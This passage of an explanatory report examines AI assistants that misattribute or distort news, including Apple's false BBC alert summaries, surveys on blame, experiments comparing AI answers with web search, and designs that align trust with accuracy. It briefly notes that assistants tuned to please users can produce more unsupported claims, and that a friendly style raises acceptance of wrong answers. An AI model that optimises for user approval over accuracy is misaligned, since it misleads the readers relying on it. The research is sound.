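| Said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules | 31% |
| Said news providers should be responsible for content linked to their name | 23% |
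| Put a high degree of fault on the technology | 20% |
| Put a high degree of fault on its makers | 18% |
| Put a high degree of fault on news providers | 13% |

Between 13% and 35% of people hold the outlet responsible, depending on the question. The 35% agreed with a statement put to them, and the BBC calls their agreement instinctive. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially when they answer fast. The 36%, 31% and 23% add up to 90%, so respondents probably had to choose one party, and news providers came last. When the question was about fault, the technology and its makers both ranked slightly above the outlet.

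The last three rows add up to 51%, so even if no respondent is counted in more than one of them, about half of the public didn't strongly blame the technology, its makers or the outlet. This may be because the errors described in a survey question haven't harmed the respondent.

If the 42% and 13% figures cover the same people, at least 29% of adults would trust the outlet less without thinking it was much at fault. Similarly, someone who receives a convincing fake letter from their bank may know that the bank didn't write it and still be suspicious of the next real one. An outlet could therefore persuade everybody that an AI company made the mistake and still lose some of their trust.

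A related Ipsos study for the BBC shows how much the wording matters. *Generative AI and Audiences*, from April and May 2025, reports that 63% of British adults look to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, twice the 31% in the table, yet still hold media brands directly responsible. The study covered how media organisations themselves use AI. Holding an outlet responsible for AI text it publishes is reasonable, because it chooses to publish the text and can check it first. An outlet has no such control over what ChatGPT writes about its articles.

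### Whose mistake it looks like

When an assistant credits a false claim to an outlet, a reader who discovers the error usually can't tell whether the outlet got it wrong or the assistant changed it. How much the reader should suspect the outlet depends on how reliable they think the outlet and the assistant are.

Take the strong source from the earlier worked example, with r = 0.95 (how often the source is right), f = 0.8 (how often the answer is faithful) and u = 0.5 (how often an unfaithful answer is right anyway). Of every hundred claims credited to the outlet, four are wrong because the outlet was wrong and the assistant repeated its mistake (0.8 × 0.05). Another ten are wrong because the assistant changed the report (0.2 × 0.5). The outlet is therefore responsible for four of the 14 errors, or 29%. In general, its share is

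f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − u)].

A reader has to guess f. The next table shows what a reader who reasons correctly from each guess would conclude, with r and u as before.

| How often the reader thinks the assistant reports faithfully | Share of errors the reader would put down to the outlet |
|---|---|
| 80% | 29% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 91% |
| Always | 100% |

The more people trust an assistant to summarise accurately, the more we should expect them to blame the outlet for the assistant's errors. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports the BBC's finding that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trust AI to produce accurate summaries. In the AOP's survey, 37% of respondents did not realise that AI tools can make up information or sources. People who don't know this have little reason to suspect the assistant when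 a claim it attributes to a newspaper proves false.

The kind of error probably matters too, though the BBC's percentages above cover errors in general. Few readers would think a newsroom had written Copilot's answer that named Francis as the pope and also gave the date of his death. But Perplexity's untraceable quotations about the Birmingham refuse strike look like an outlet's own work, and a reader who saw them beside the BBC's name would have to read the cited articles to learn that the BBC had not published them.

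The same error can lead readers to blame either the assistant or the source it cites, depending on whether they click the link. Ponsford describes an answer about whether Turkey is in the European Union, in which ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on EU enlargement goals for 2040. The EU has no official policy of that name. Readers who opened the link would have found no article and blamed ChatGPT. Those who didn't could think Wikipedia had an article on the policy, and might later blame Wikipedia for the error.

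### Apple's false alerts under the BBC's name

In December 2024, some iPhone owners saw a notification under the BBC's logo with the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was accused of killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The text came from a feature of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, that condensed a group of notifications into a short summary.

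Several other alerts were wrong.

| Outlet named | What the summary said | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Luke Littler had won the PDC World Darts final | The final had not yet taken place |
| BBC Sport | Rafael Nadal, described as Brazilian, had come out as gay | The story was about a different player |
| The New York Times | Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest |

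Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists the errors about Mangione, Littler and Nadal, and ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* adds that the tennis story was about someone else. The Netanyahu summary appears in a December 2024 blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, who understood that a small Apple language model with three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) wrote the summaries on the phone.

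Apple's software did much less than an assistant that searches the web. The outlets had sent the notifications themselves, so the software didn't have to find articles or choose sources. It only had to rewrite text that was already as short as a headline. Leaving the word "warrant" out of a headline about an arrest warrant makes it a headline about an arrest. The attribution was right in a narrow sense, because the notifications did come from the BBC and The New York Times, but the summaries no longer matched what the outlets had sent.

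The BBC complained to Apple in mid-December. According to TechTarget's *Implications of Apple AI generating false news summaries*, the investigative newsroom ProPublica also alerted the company. Apple did not reply to the BBC until January. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Apple's AI headlines are more of a break from reality*, Apple said the features were still in beta, or public testing, and promised an update to "further clarify" when the text was a summary by Apple Intelligence.

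Critics thought this was too little. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, called on Apple to remove the feature. In mid-January Apple removed it for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next software update, iOS 18.3. Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that the summaries were "temporarily unavailable" and would return in a future update once it had improved them.

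Apple's first remedy, a clearer label, and its second, removing the summaries, dealt with different problems. A reader who doesn't know that software has rewritten an alert assumes, in effect, that the text is always faithful (the last row of the table on blame), so every error counts against the BBC. The label would have told readers that Apple's software had written the summary and let them divide the blame more fairly. It would not have stopped anyone from believing that Mangione had shot himself, whereas removing the summaries kept such errors from reaching readers.

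The incident was also unusually bad for the outlets because of where the errors appeared. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question knows that ChatGPT is answering, but these people had installed the BBC's app and chosen to receive its alerts, so they had good reason to think the words were the BBC's. Northeastern Global News opened an article about the incident by quoting the false text as what "the BBC News headline" read, before explaining that it was not a BBC headline.

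The BBC could do little about it. A newspaper that prints a mistake can correct the page and publish an apology, but the BBC's own text was correct from the start. About a month passed between its complaint and the removal of the feature.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the alerts lowered trust in the BBC. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* notes that the summaries were optional and worked only on the latest iPhones. Researchers could have compared trust in the BBC among its app users whose phones had the feature and those whose phones did not, before and after December 2024. People who buy the newest phones differ from others, but a change in the gap between the groups would still have been informative.

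### From a survey answer to a lost reputation

The 42% who say they would trust an outlet less are predicting how they would react to an error they know about. Most readers of a wrong answer never find out that it is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people each read an answer that cites an outlet, that 14% of the answers contain an error, and that one in ten readers of a wrong answer notices the error. Fourteen people would notice, and if 42% of them reacted as they predicted, about six would think less of the outlet. All 1,000 would have seen the outlet's name beside the answer and could have believed the answer more because of it.

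The damage could still build up. At the same rates, someone who read ten such answers a week would notice about seven errors a year. If they all concerned one outlet, they might affect the reader's opinion of it more than anything it published, particularly if the reader seldom visits its site. They would probably matter less to someone who has read the same newspaper for 20 years and has plenty of other evidence about it.

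An assistant's error might even help an outlet, because a reader who learns that the assistant garbled a BBC report may go directly to the BBC next time. Correct answers that name an outlet could also introduce it to people who had never heard of it, but the surveys didn't cover this. They covered only errors or trust that people already had, so they can't show whether being cited does an outlet more good than harm.

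Both sponsors had an interest in the results. The AOP wants AI companies to pay its members or send them readers, and a finding that answers depend on publishers' reputations supports its case. Reeves uses that finding to argue that AI companies can't survive without publishers. The BBC had already fought Apple over the false alerts when it published evidence that AI errors hurt the outlets named in the answers. Ipsos ran the surveys for both, which makes invented or slanted numbers unlikely, but the sponsors decided which results to highlight. The BBC emphasised the 35% who instinctively held the source responsible, a much higher figure than the 13% who put a high degree of fault on news providers.

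No published experiment seems to have measured people's trust in a real outlet before and after they saw AI errors attributed to it. Researchers could easily design one. They could ask people how much they trust several outlets, show them answers over some weeks that credit one of those outlets, chosen at random, with errors in some of the answers, and then ask about the outlets again. They could measure the effect on reputation by comparing outlets credited with errors to outlets credited with correct answers. They could also test the AOP's claim by comparing people's trust in the same answer when it is credited to different outlets. One error would probably change little, just as one bad link changed little in Li and Aral's experiment, so the study would need several errors per person and thousands of participants.

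## Answers compared with lists of links: mistakes, learning and opinions

A reader who accepts an assistant's answer instead of opening five pages saves time but loses the chance to notice that two of the pages disagree. Several research teams have tried to measure these gains and losses by randomly giving some people an AI answer and others a list of links.

### Choosing between two cars

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans in spring 2023 to imagine they ran a delivery service and had to choose between two sport utility vehicles. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each choice had a right answer. Some participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links. Others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replied in a paragraph. The tool could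 not search the web and gave no sources.

Each person made five choices. The first four were between popular vehicles that GPT-3.5 usually described correctly. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, making the roomier vehicle look smaller.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
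| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, four easy pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the easy pairs could be chance. On the 4Runner pair, all 51 people in this group chose correctly if the tool gave them a right answer and wrongly if it gave them a wrong one. Most of those who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who asked once and got a right answer tended to reword it. Nobody who got the wrong answer asked again, although its cargo figure was implausibly small. The two groups rated their information as about equally reliable.

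By these figures, the tool's users would make fewer right choices overall once about one question in 16 was as hard for the model as the one about the 4Runner. If their small lead on the easy pairs was due to chance, any question that hard would put them behind, and their only gain would be the time they saved.

The researchers chose the last pair because GPT-3.5 got it wrong, so the 47% does not measure how often people make such mistakes in everyday use. Participants also had no links to check and received the same pay whatever they chose. Spatharioti and colleagues concede that some may have thought their job was to pass on the tool's answer. GPT-3.5 is out of date, and a 2026 assistant could look up the 4Runner's dimensions, but people's readiness to accept a fluent answer may have changed less.

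### Highlighting doubtful figures

A second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether a warning would make them check the tool's answers. This tool ran on GPT-3, an even older model, because OpenAI's software for it showed the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it generated. One group saw measurements in red if their probability was 50% or less. Another group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a third saw plain text. Participants made three choices, and the model was likely to give wrong figures only on the last.

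The table shows the results for that last choice. The query counts come from the first version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023).

| | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query, only 2 of 19 with plain text asked a meaningful follow-up question, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the second choice, where the answer was reliable, and 15 of 31 on the third, where it often wasn't.

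Participants' ratings of the tool's reliability did not clearly differ between the groups, whereas highlighting lowered trust in Li and Aral's experiment. The two results may not conflict, because people can become more careful about a single number without changing their rating of the whole tool.

Highlighting doubled accuracy, but only to about 50%, which is what someone would get by tossing a coin between the two cars. The design also favoured highlighting, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the last pair. A second query therefore usually brought the right figures, but in ordinary use an assistant may repeat its mistake. Highlighting also fails when a model gives a wrong figure a high probability, and the researchers note that training a model on people's preferences can make its probabilities a worse guide to accuracy.

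Highlighting also slowed people down. Both groups with colours took longer than the plain-text group on the last choice, and the group with red and green was slower on the easy choices too. Aral and colleagues nevertheless describe highlighting as reducing over-reliance without sacrificing speed.

### Tests with newer tools

Nobody seems to have repeated the car experiment with a current model, but later studies are similar. *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes a test in which 1,503 Americans chose the best of three smartphones or theme parks. They used either ChatGPT or Google and could also open other sites. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises what appears to be the same study and reports that the ChatGPT users visited fewer sites and did no worse. This supports the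 finding on the easy pairs. The study doesn't seem to have included questions chosen because ChatGPT got them wrong.

Results for AI Overviews look worse. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people who answered health questions with an AI Overview on the page were significantly less likely to be right than people shown ten ordinary links, but about as confident. A third group, which had a "copilot" meant to support people's own judgement, did not differ clearly from the group with links. The study covered only three topics, and the share of right answers ranged from 89% on melatonin to 33% on traction, so other topics might have changed the result.

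Yazan and colleagues tested whether access to the rest of the web protects people from a chatbot's wrong answers. In 2025 they recruited 199 people through Prolific and gave each of them six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animal was the first shown to recognise itself in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and the researchers made three of the six answers right and three wrong. Participants could consult anything else they liked, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

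Many people still accepted wrong answers, and others rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended more on the person than on the answer. Some checked everything and others never checked. A few of those who checked everything did so because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. People who already trusted chatbots were among those likely to accept an answer without checking. Users were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers when its style was friendly than when it was neutral.

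People who consulted a second AI source were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. This does not show that another assistant is generally a better check than a web page, because the researchers had planted the errors and there was no particular reason for another assistant to make the same ones. Two assistants that draw on the same mistaken page could easily agree. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, a far higher share than people meet in practice. People have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right, so the experiment may exaggerate how often checking is worthwhile.

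### Writing advice for a friend

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, both professors of marketing, studied what people learn when they want to understand a topic, rather than make a choice such as which car to buy. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, appeared in PNAS Nexus in October 2025 and covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Typically, people researched an everyday topic with either a language model or ordinary web search and then wrote advice for a friend.

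*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experimental designs. In the first experiment, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or Google. In the second, 1,979 participants each typed one query and received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, everyone used Google to learn how to lead a healthier life, and the researchers compared its AI Overviews with its ordinary results.

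People who used the summaries spent less time learning than people who read web pages, and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter and more alike.

The researchers then had the advice rated by 1,501 other people who didn't know how the writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found the advice based on language models less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings are the strongest part of the evidence because they don't depend on how much the writers thought they had learned.

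Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* lists the writers' own reports, ratings by human judges and software that analyses text, but none of these is a test of knowledge. Someone may write three lines because they know little or because they are in a hurry, and participants received the same pay however good their advice was. Similar texts aren't necessarily worse, either, since 200 people who all recommend planting tomatoes after the last frost are giving sound advice.

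### Why comparing sources might help people learn

Melumad and Yun think that people learn less from a summary because it does the work of finding and combining sources for them. NMSU, where Yun teaches, quotes him as saying that language models "collapse that effort into a single summary". Suppose a gardener opens three pages and finds two different dates for planting beans. She has to work out why they differ, and may discover that the date depends on her local climate. If she reads this in a summary instead, she gets the same fact without solving the puzzle that might have helped her remember it.

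The second experiment supports this explanation, because both groups saw the same facts. Hedrih reports that the differences remained even when the summaries included live web links. An earlier study, summarised in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, also found that people who researched online with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, while those who used a search engine seemed to engage more deeply with the subject.

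But the summary groups also spent less time on the task, so they might have learned as much per minute as the others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same time and then test what they knew, ideally some weeks later.

Other research points the other way. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies. Language model use was generally associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, and moderate gains in reasoning and learners' independence. According to one of the four, the gains in independence were more fragile. The underlying studies use quite different methods, and the article treats their findings as provisional.

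Adding a summary to a source also seems to work better than replacing the source with one. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment in which people who watched a video did better on a test straight afterwards if they also had an AI-written summary or a mind map. In another, people scored higher on a story when it came with AI summaries or pictures. These people still watched the video or read the story, whereas Melumad and Yun's summary readers may have read little besides the summary. Both sets of results would make sense if a summary helps people organise material they also study but does less for those who read nothing else.

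### Summaries that take a side

An answer can also influence what people think of a disputed question, even if it adds no new facts. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this in April 2025 with 2,004 American adults, recruited on Prolific to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person saw a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of its twelve results, shown in random order, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

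About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, labelled as an AI Overview, at the top or middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the headlines and snippets on the same page, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated, on six-point scales, how good or bad the product or practice was, how likely they were to use it and whether they supported restrictions on it.

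| Shift towards the summary's side, compared with no summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| View of the policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

A shift of 0.4 is equivalent to two in five people moving one point. Summaries of benefits clearly changed only attitudes, while summaries of harms changed all three.

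Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, by 0.15 for benefits and 0.26 for harms, though only the difference for harms was clear on its own. The table averages both positions, so a summary of harms moved attitudes by roughly 0.53 at the top and 0.27 in the middle. Google puts most of its summaries at the top. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views. It did not affect how much people said they trusted the summary, so readers may not notice this influence.

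The summaries generally had more effect on people who trusted AI more. Summaries of benefits clearly changed attitudes only among people who rated their trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6, and intentions only among those above about 4.4. Trust also affected how much summaries of harms changed intentions and policy views, but not clearly how much they changed attitudes. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. However, participants rated their trust and familiarity after seeing the page, so some could have trusted AI more because they liked the summary.

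The experiment shows that a one-sided summary can change people's views, but not that Google's summaries usually do. An AI Overview that gave both sides might have a much smaller effect. The researchers also didn't test a one-sided summary by a human writer, or a page with the four favourable results at the top, so the effect may have little to do with AI. People who saw a summary of benefits read the case for benefits twice. The results had invented addresses and couldn't be clicked. Participants answered straight away, so the study doesn't show whether their new views lasted.

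A summary that changes people's views may also leave them better informed. Health agencies warn against drinking raw milk, so a reader who decides against it after reading a summary of its harms is probably better informed than one who gives equal weight to four headlines for it and four against. The risk is that someone else chooses the emphasis, and readers of a single summary can't see what it leaves out. In a conversation, readers may also limit what they see through their own questions. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people who searched with a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views than people who used a conventional results page. An opinionated model also strengthened the views they already held.

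### When the alternative is not reading

Most of these experiments paid people to research something, whereas many everyday searches involve no reading beyond the results page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than half of the searches that would have produced a summary led to no click even when the researchers hid it. In those searches, people without a summary relied on the few lines of text under each link, and perhaps a guess. Melumad and Yun's results therefore apply mainly to people who would otherwise have opened the pages.

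Answers save time, which is a real benefit. People in the car experiment saved nearly two minutes on each choice and rated the experience far higher. The benefit may be smaller for everyday searches, since Agarwal and Sen removed the summaries from some people's searches and found them as satisfied as everyone else.

Assistants also let people ask their full question. Spatharioti and colleagues found that only about 0.4% of Bing searches for 25 popular sport utility vehicles in the first half of 2022 named two vehicles, although buyers usually want to compare models. In their experiment, queries to the GPT-3.5 tool contained on average 3.4 of the five elements of the full question, compared with 1.8 for queries to the search engine. The search group still managed well, partly because many of them found pages that already compared the two cars.

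Someone who doesn't understand a web page can also ask an assistant to explain it more simply, then ask about whatever is still unclear. Neither the car experiment nor the one on attitudes allowed for this, since the GPT-3.5 tool treated every query as new and the search page was a fixed image. Such explanations may matter most to people who would otherwise have given up on a technical page, but they are also the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

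People may also spend the time they save on further reading. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings as consistent with a link between using language models and exploring more of the web, along with a change in which parts of it get attention. This is only an association, and curious people may be more likely both to use language models and to visit many different sites.

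## Assistant designs meant to match trust to accuracy

In the car experiment, colouring doubtful figures red made people ask again and doubled their accuracy. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links made people trust the answers slightly more, even when one of the links was bad. Neither change altered the answer's wording. Companies can make many such changes, and people recommend them for different reasons that are easy to confuse.

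### Credit, trust and contact

Some designs are meant to credit the right source. Others are meant to help readers believe right answers and doubt wrong ones. Still others are meant to get readers to open the source pages, or at least notice who published them.

A design can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the answer, and the researchers' software then searched Google for its text and attached the top results as the valid citations. A reader could use those pages to check the answer, but they were not its sources.

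Crediting sources properly doesn't guarantee a true answer either. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) describes a way to train models to cite more accurately, and cautions that a correctly cited passage can still be false, or misleading out of context. Someone can also visit a newspaper's site often and know it well without ever checking what an assistant said about it.

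*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), which the BBC and the EBU produced as a companion to their test of four assistants, sets out what newsrooms want from assistants. Key claims should have sources, and each source should be relevant, contain the information cited and be easy to open. The assistant should attribute each source correctly and disclose any partisan ties the source has. Most of these requests concern credit and the quality of the answer. Answers should also convey how certain a claim is, according to the toolkit, which bears on trust, but the toolkit sets no goal for how many readers should visit the sources.

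Aral and colleagues want every nontrivial claim in an AI answer to link to the supporting passage, and claims that reputable sources dispute to carry a badge. They also want companies to draw on a wider range of sources and publish how often people click through. They suggest that readers follow a "two-click rule" and open at least two primary sources before making a medical, financial, legal or civic decision. They expect links for each claim to reduce over-reliance and send traffic to publishers, but a link could do either without the other. They also call for experiments that randomly assign such features, since there is still little evidence of what most of them do.

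### The acceptance gap

One way to test whether trust follows accuracy is to subtract the share of wrong answers that readers accept from the share of right answers that they accept. The difference is zero for a reader who accepts everything or rejects everything, and 100 percentage points for a reader who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

In a hypothetical example, readers accept 80% of an assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A new design raises these figures to 90% and 75%. Readers now trust the assistant more, so the design would probably look like a success in a survey. But they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two figures has shrunk from 20 points to 15.

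Readers may still be better off. If 86% of the answers are right, as in the earlier worked example, then for every hundred answers the new design leads readers to accept 8.6 more right ones and 2.1 more wrong ones. This helps readers overall unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The design might therefore be acceptable for looking up a film's running time but not the dose of a medicine. If fewer than 60% of the assistant's answers were right, readers would make more mistakes than before.

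Calculating the gap requires an experiment with both right and wrong answers, and many experiments on trust don't include both. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for such studies, recommends varying whether the AI's advice is correct and reporting responses to each separately.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 experiment with 308 American adults that tested how explanations and source links affect whether people accept an assistant's answers. Participants answered obscure questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Half of the replies they saw from an invented assistant called Theta were wrong. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links from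 Perplexity, or both. The researchers counted a reply as accepted when the participant submitted the same answer.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap in the first row is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. The differences between rows therefore matter more than the gaps themselves. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a design meant to match trust to accuracy should. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the links'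 effect on wrong answers, and real assistants nearly always explain their answers.

This result looks more encouraging than those of the experiments in which false links did little harm to trust, but Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and generally accurate, so a reader who opened one could find out that Theta was wrong. People clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. If links affected only the people who clicked, more than a third of those who clicked when shown a wrong answer without an explanation must have changed their minds. Some people also judged answers by whether they had links, without opening them, since 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

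### Links that jump to the passage

Most assistants link to a whole page, so the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. Even among 203 people who review academic papers, surveyed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 63% struggled to find the exact passage that supported a claim. A link that opens the page at the right sentence would solve this, but it wouldn't give reviewers access to the cited paper, a problem 40% reported. The BBC and EBU toolkit also counts a source as hard to check if it is behind a paywall or in a different language from the answer.

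*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that helps readers check AI answers about scientific research. When the reader clicks on a sentence, the software splits it into separate claims and shows how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict each one. The reader can scan the excerpts, then open a paper with the relevant passage highlighted. If that passage relies on another study, the reader can also bring up excerpts from that study. This also helps with credit, because it leads readers to the people who did the research.

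Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this tool, and ten minutes on another claim with a chatbot that answers questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A specialist who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.0 with this tool and 2.9 with the chatbot. Claims rewritten after using this tool were also more factually correct (4.1 against 3.1). Participants recognised more of the evidence too (51% against 17%), but the researchers had chosen the test items from the evidence their tool displayed.

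These students read papers regularly and were told to review the evidence, so the experiment shows that people who have decided to check can do it better. It doesn't show that other people would start checking, and it didn't measure an acceptance gap. All 15 students filtered the excerpts for direct support at least once, but only seven filtered for direct contradictions. The others may have seen the contradictions in the full list.

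### Previews and quotations

A hover preview is a small box that appears when the reader points at a citation and shows the source's title, site and a few lines of text. Seven of the nine assistants that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 offered some kind of preview. For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues watched 21 people with doctoral-level training use Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat alongside Google. Twelve had difficulty with numbered citations, and one of them said she never saw such citations in her job or daily life. Users of Copilot's previews said they understood better where the information came from.

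Previews also give readers less reason to open the page. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 Americans researched a political or scientific question with a Perplexity model and wrote a short essay. People with hover previews clicked on sources an average of 0.32 times each. The average was highest, at 0.85, for people whose layout hid the list of sources behind a button.

*Seeing to Think?*, by the same two researchers, repeated the comparison with 372 people, who also had to cite at least four sources in their essays. The table gives per-person averages for the whole session.

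| Layout | Pointed at a source's details | Opened a source | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover preview | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List below each answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar beside the text | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

The first column favours the bottom two layouts because a mouse easily crosses details that are always on the screen, so the other columns are more informative. People with hover previews put an average of 5.4 citations in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times, so they must have cited most of their sources after seeing no more than a preview. A preview may be enough to confirm a date, but it brings the publisher almost nothing, and a few lines of text can't show that a page is satirical or that its next paragraph takes the claim back.

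The four layouts did not clearly change how much people said they trusted the assistant, but they did affect how a language model scored their essays for critical thinking. The sidebar raised scores when the answers cited many sources and lowered them when they cited few. By the published coefficients, scores were higher with the sidebar than with the hidden list above roughly 18 citations per session, and people saw about 26 on average. He and Liu suggest that a sidebar works as an external memory, so readers don't have to keep track of many sources in their heads.

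An assistant can also quote the supporting passage in its answer. Software can check a quotation more reliably than a paraphrase, because it only has to find the same words on the page. The toolkit describes an answer in which Perplexity quoted a statement about Turkey as saying that the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet", when the original said they "are not up for negotiation". Comparing the two texts would have caught this error, but it would not have flagged Gemini's quotations from a comedy segment if Gemini had copied them exactly.

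### Checking support before showing the answer

Automatic support checking does some of this work for the reader. After the assistant drafts an answer, software splits it into claims and compares each one with the page it cites. The assistant can then delete any claim the page doesn't support, rewrite it or look for a better source.

The case for these designs goes back to the first generative search engines. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports an audit in which human raters checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful often had more unsupported sentences or inaccurate citations, so a company that adjusts its assistant to please users could make the problem worse.

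The software must be able to judge whether sources support a statement, and it has improved. In 2024, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-4o for this task, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62). In the 2026 audit of browser summaries, GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94% of sentences.

Suppose a checker removes 80% of unfaithful claims but also 5% of faithful ones. In the earlier example of a strong source and an assistant that is faithful 80% of the time, it would leave 76 faithful claims and four unfaithful ones out of every 100. Of the remaining claims, 95% would be faithful and about 93% would be right, up from 86% right before the check. However, the answer would lose 20 of every 100 claims, including four faithful ones.

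This design helps even people who never click through to the sources. It makes answers more accurate but doesn't make readers more discerning, so it may not change the acceptance gap at all. Still, someone who believes every answer would see about half as many errors. The design does less to ensure proper credit, since it would approve the Cloverdale Mall answer, and it can't detect errors in the source itself.

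### Badges for disputed claims

A badge would mark claims on which reputable sources disagree. Readers often can't see such disagreement now. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat gave one-sided answers to 50% to 80% of loaded questions on debated topics. The toolkit describes a Copilot answer that drew on a radio debate but gave only one side's view, and another that presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

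Aral and colleagues cite the car experiment in support of badges, but it tested only highlighting based on the model's own probabilities, not on disagreement among sources. A model can be confident about a claim that experts dispute, or unsure about one that nobody disputes. Li and Aral's orange highlighting, which marked conflicting evidence and lowered trust, is closer to a badge.

A badge also requires somebody to decide which sources are reputable. If the standard is too loose, a handful of websites could get the claim that vaccines are safe marked as disputed. If it is too strict, real disputes will go unmarked, and readers may take the lack of a badge to mean that everybody agrees. Badges would widen the acceptance gap only if they appeared more often on wrong claims than on right ones, and on many disputed questions nobody yet knows which claims are wrong.

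Some warnings avoid this difficulty because they point to a contradiction within the answer. One of Theta's wrong replies said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. They suggest that assistants highlight such contradictions, but a company that can detect them could have the assistant correct the answer instead.

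### Names and dates in the sentence

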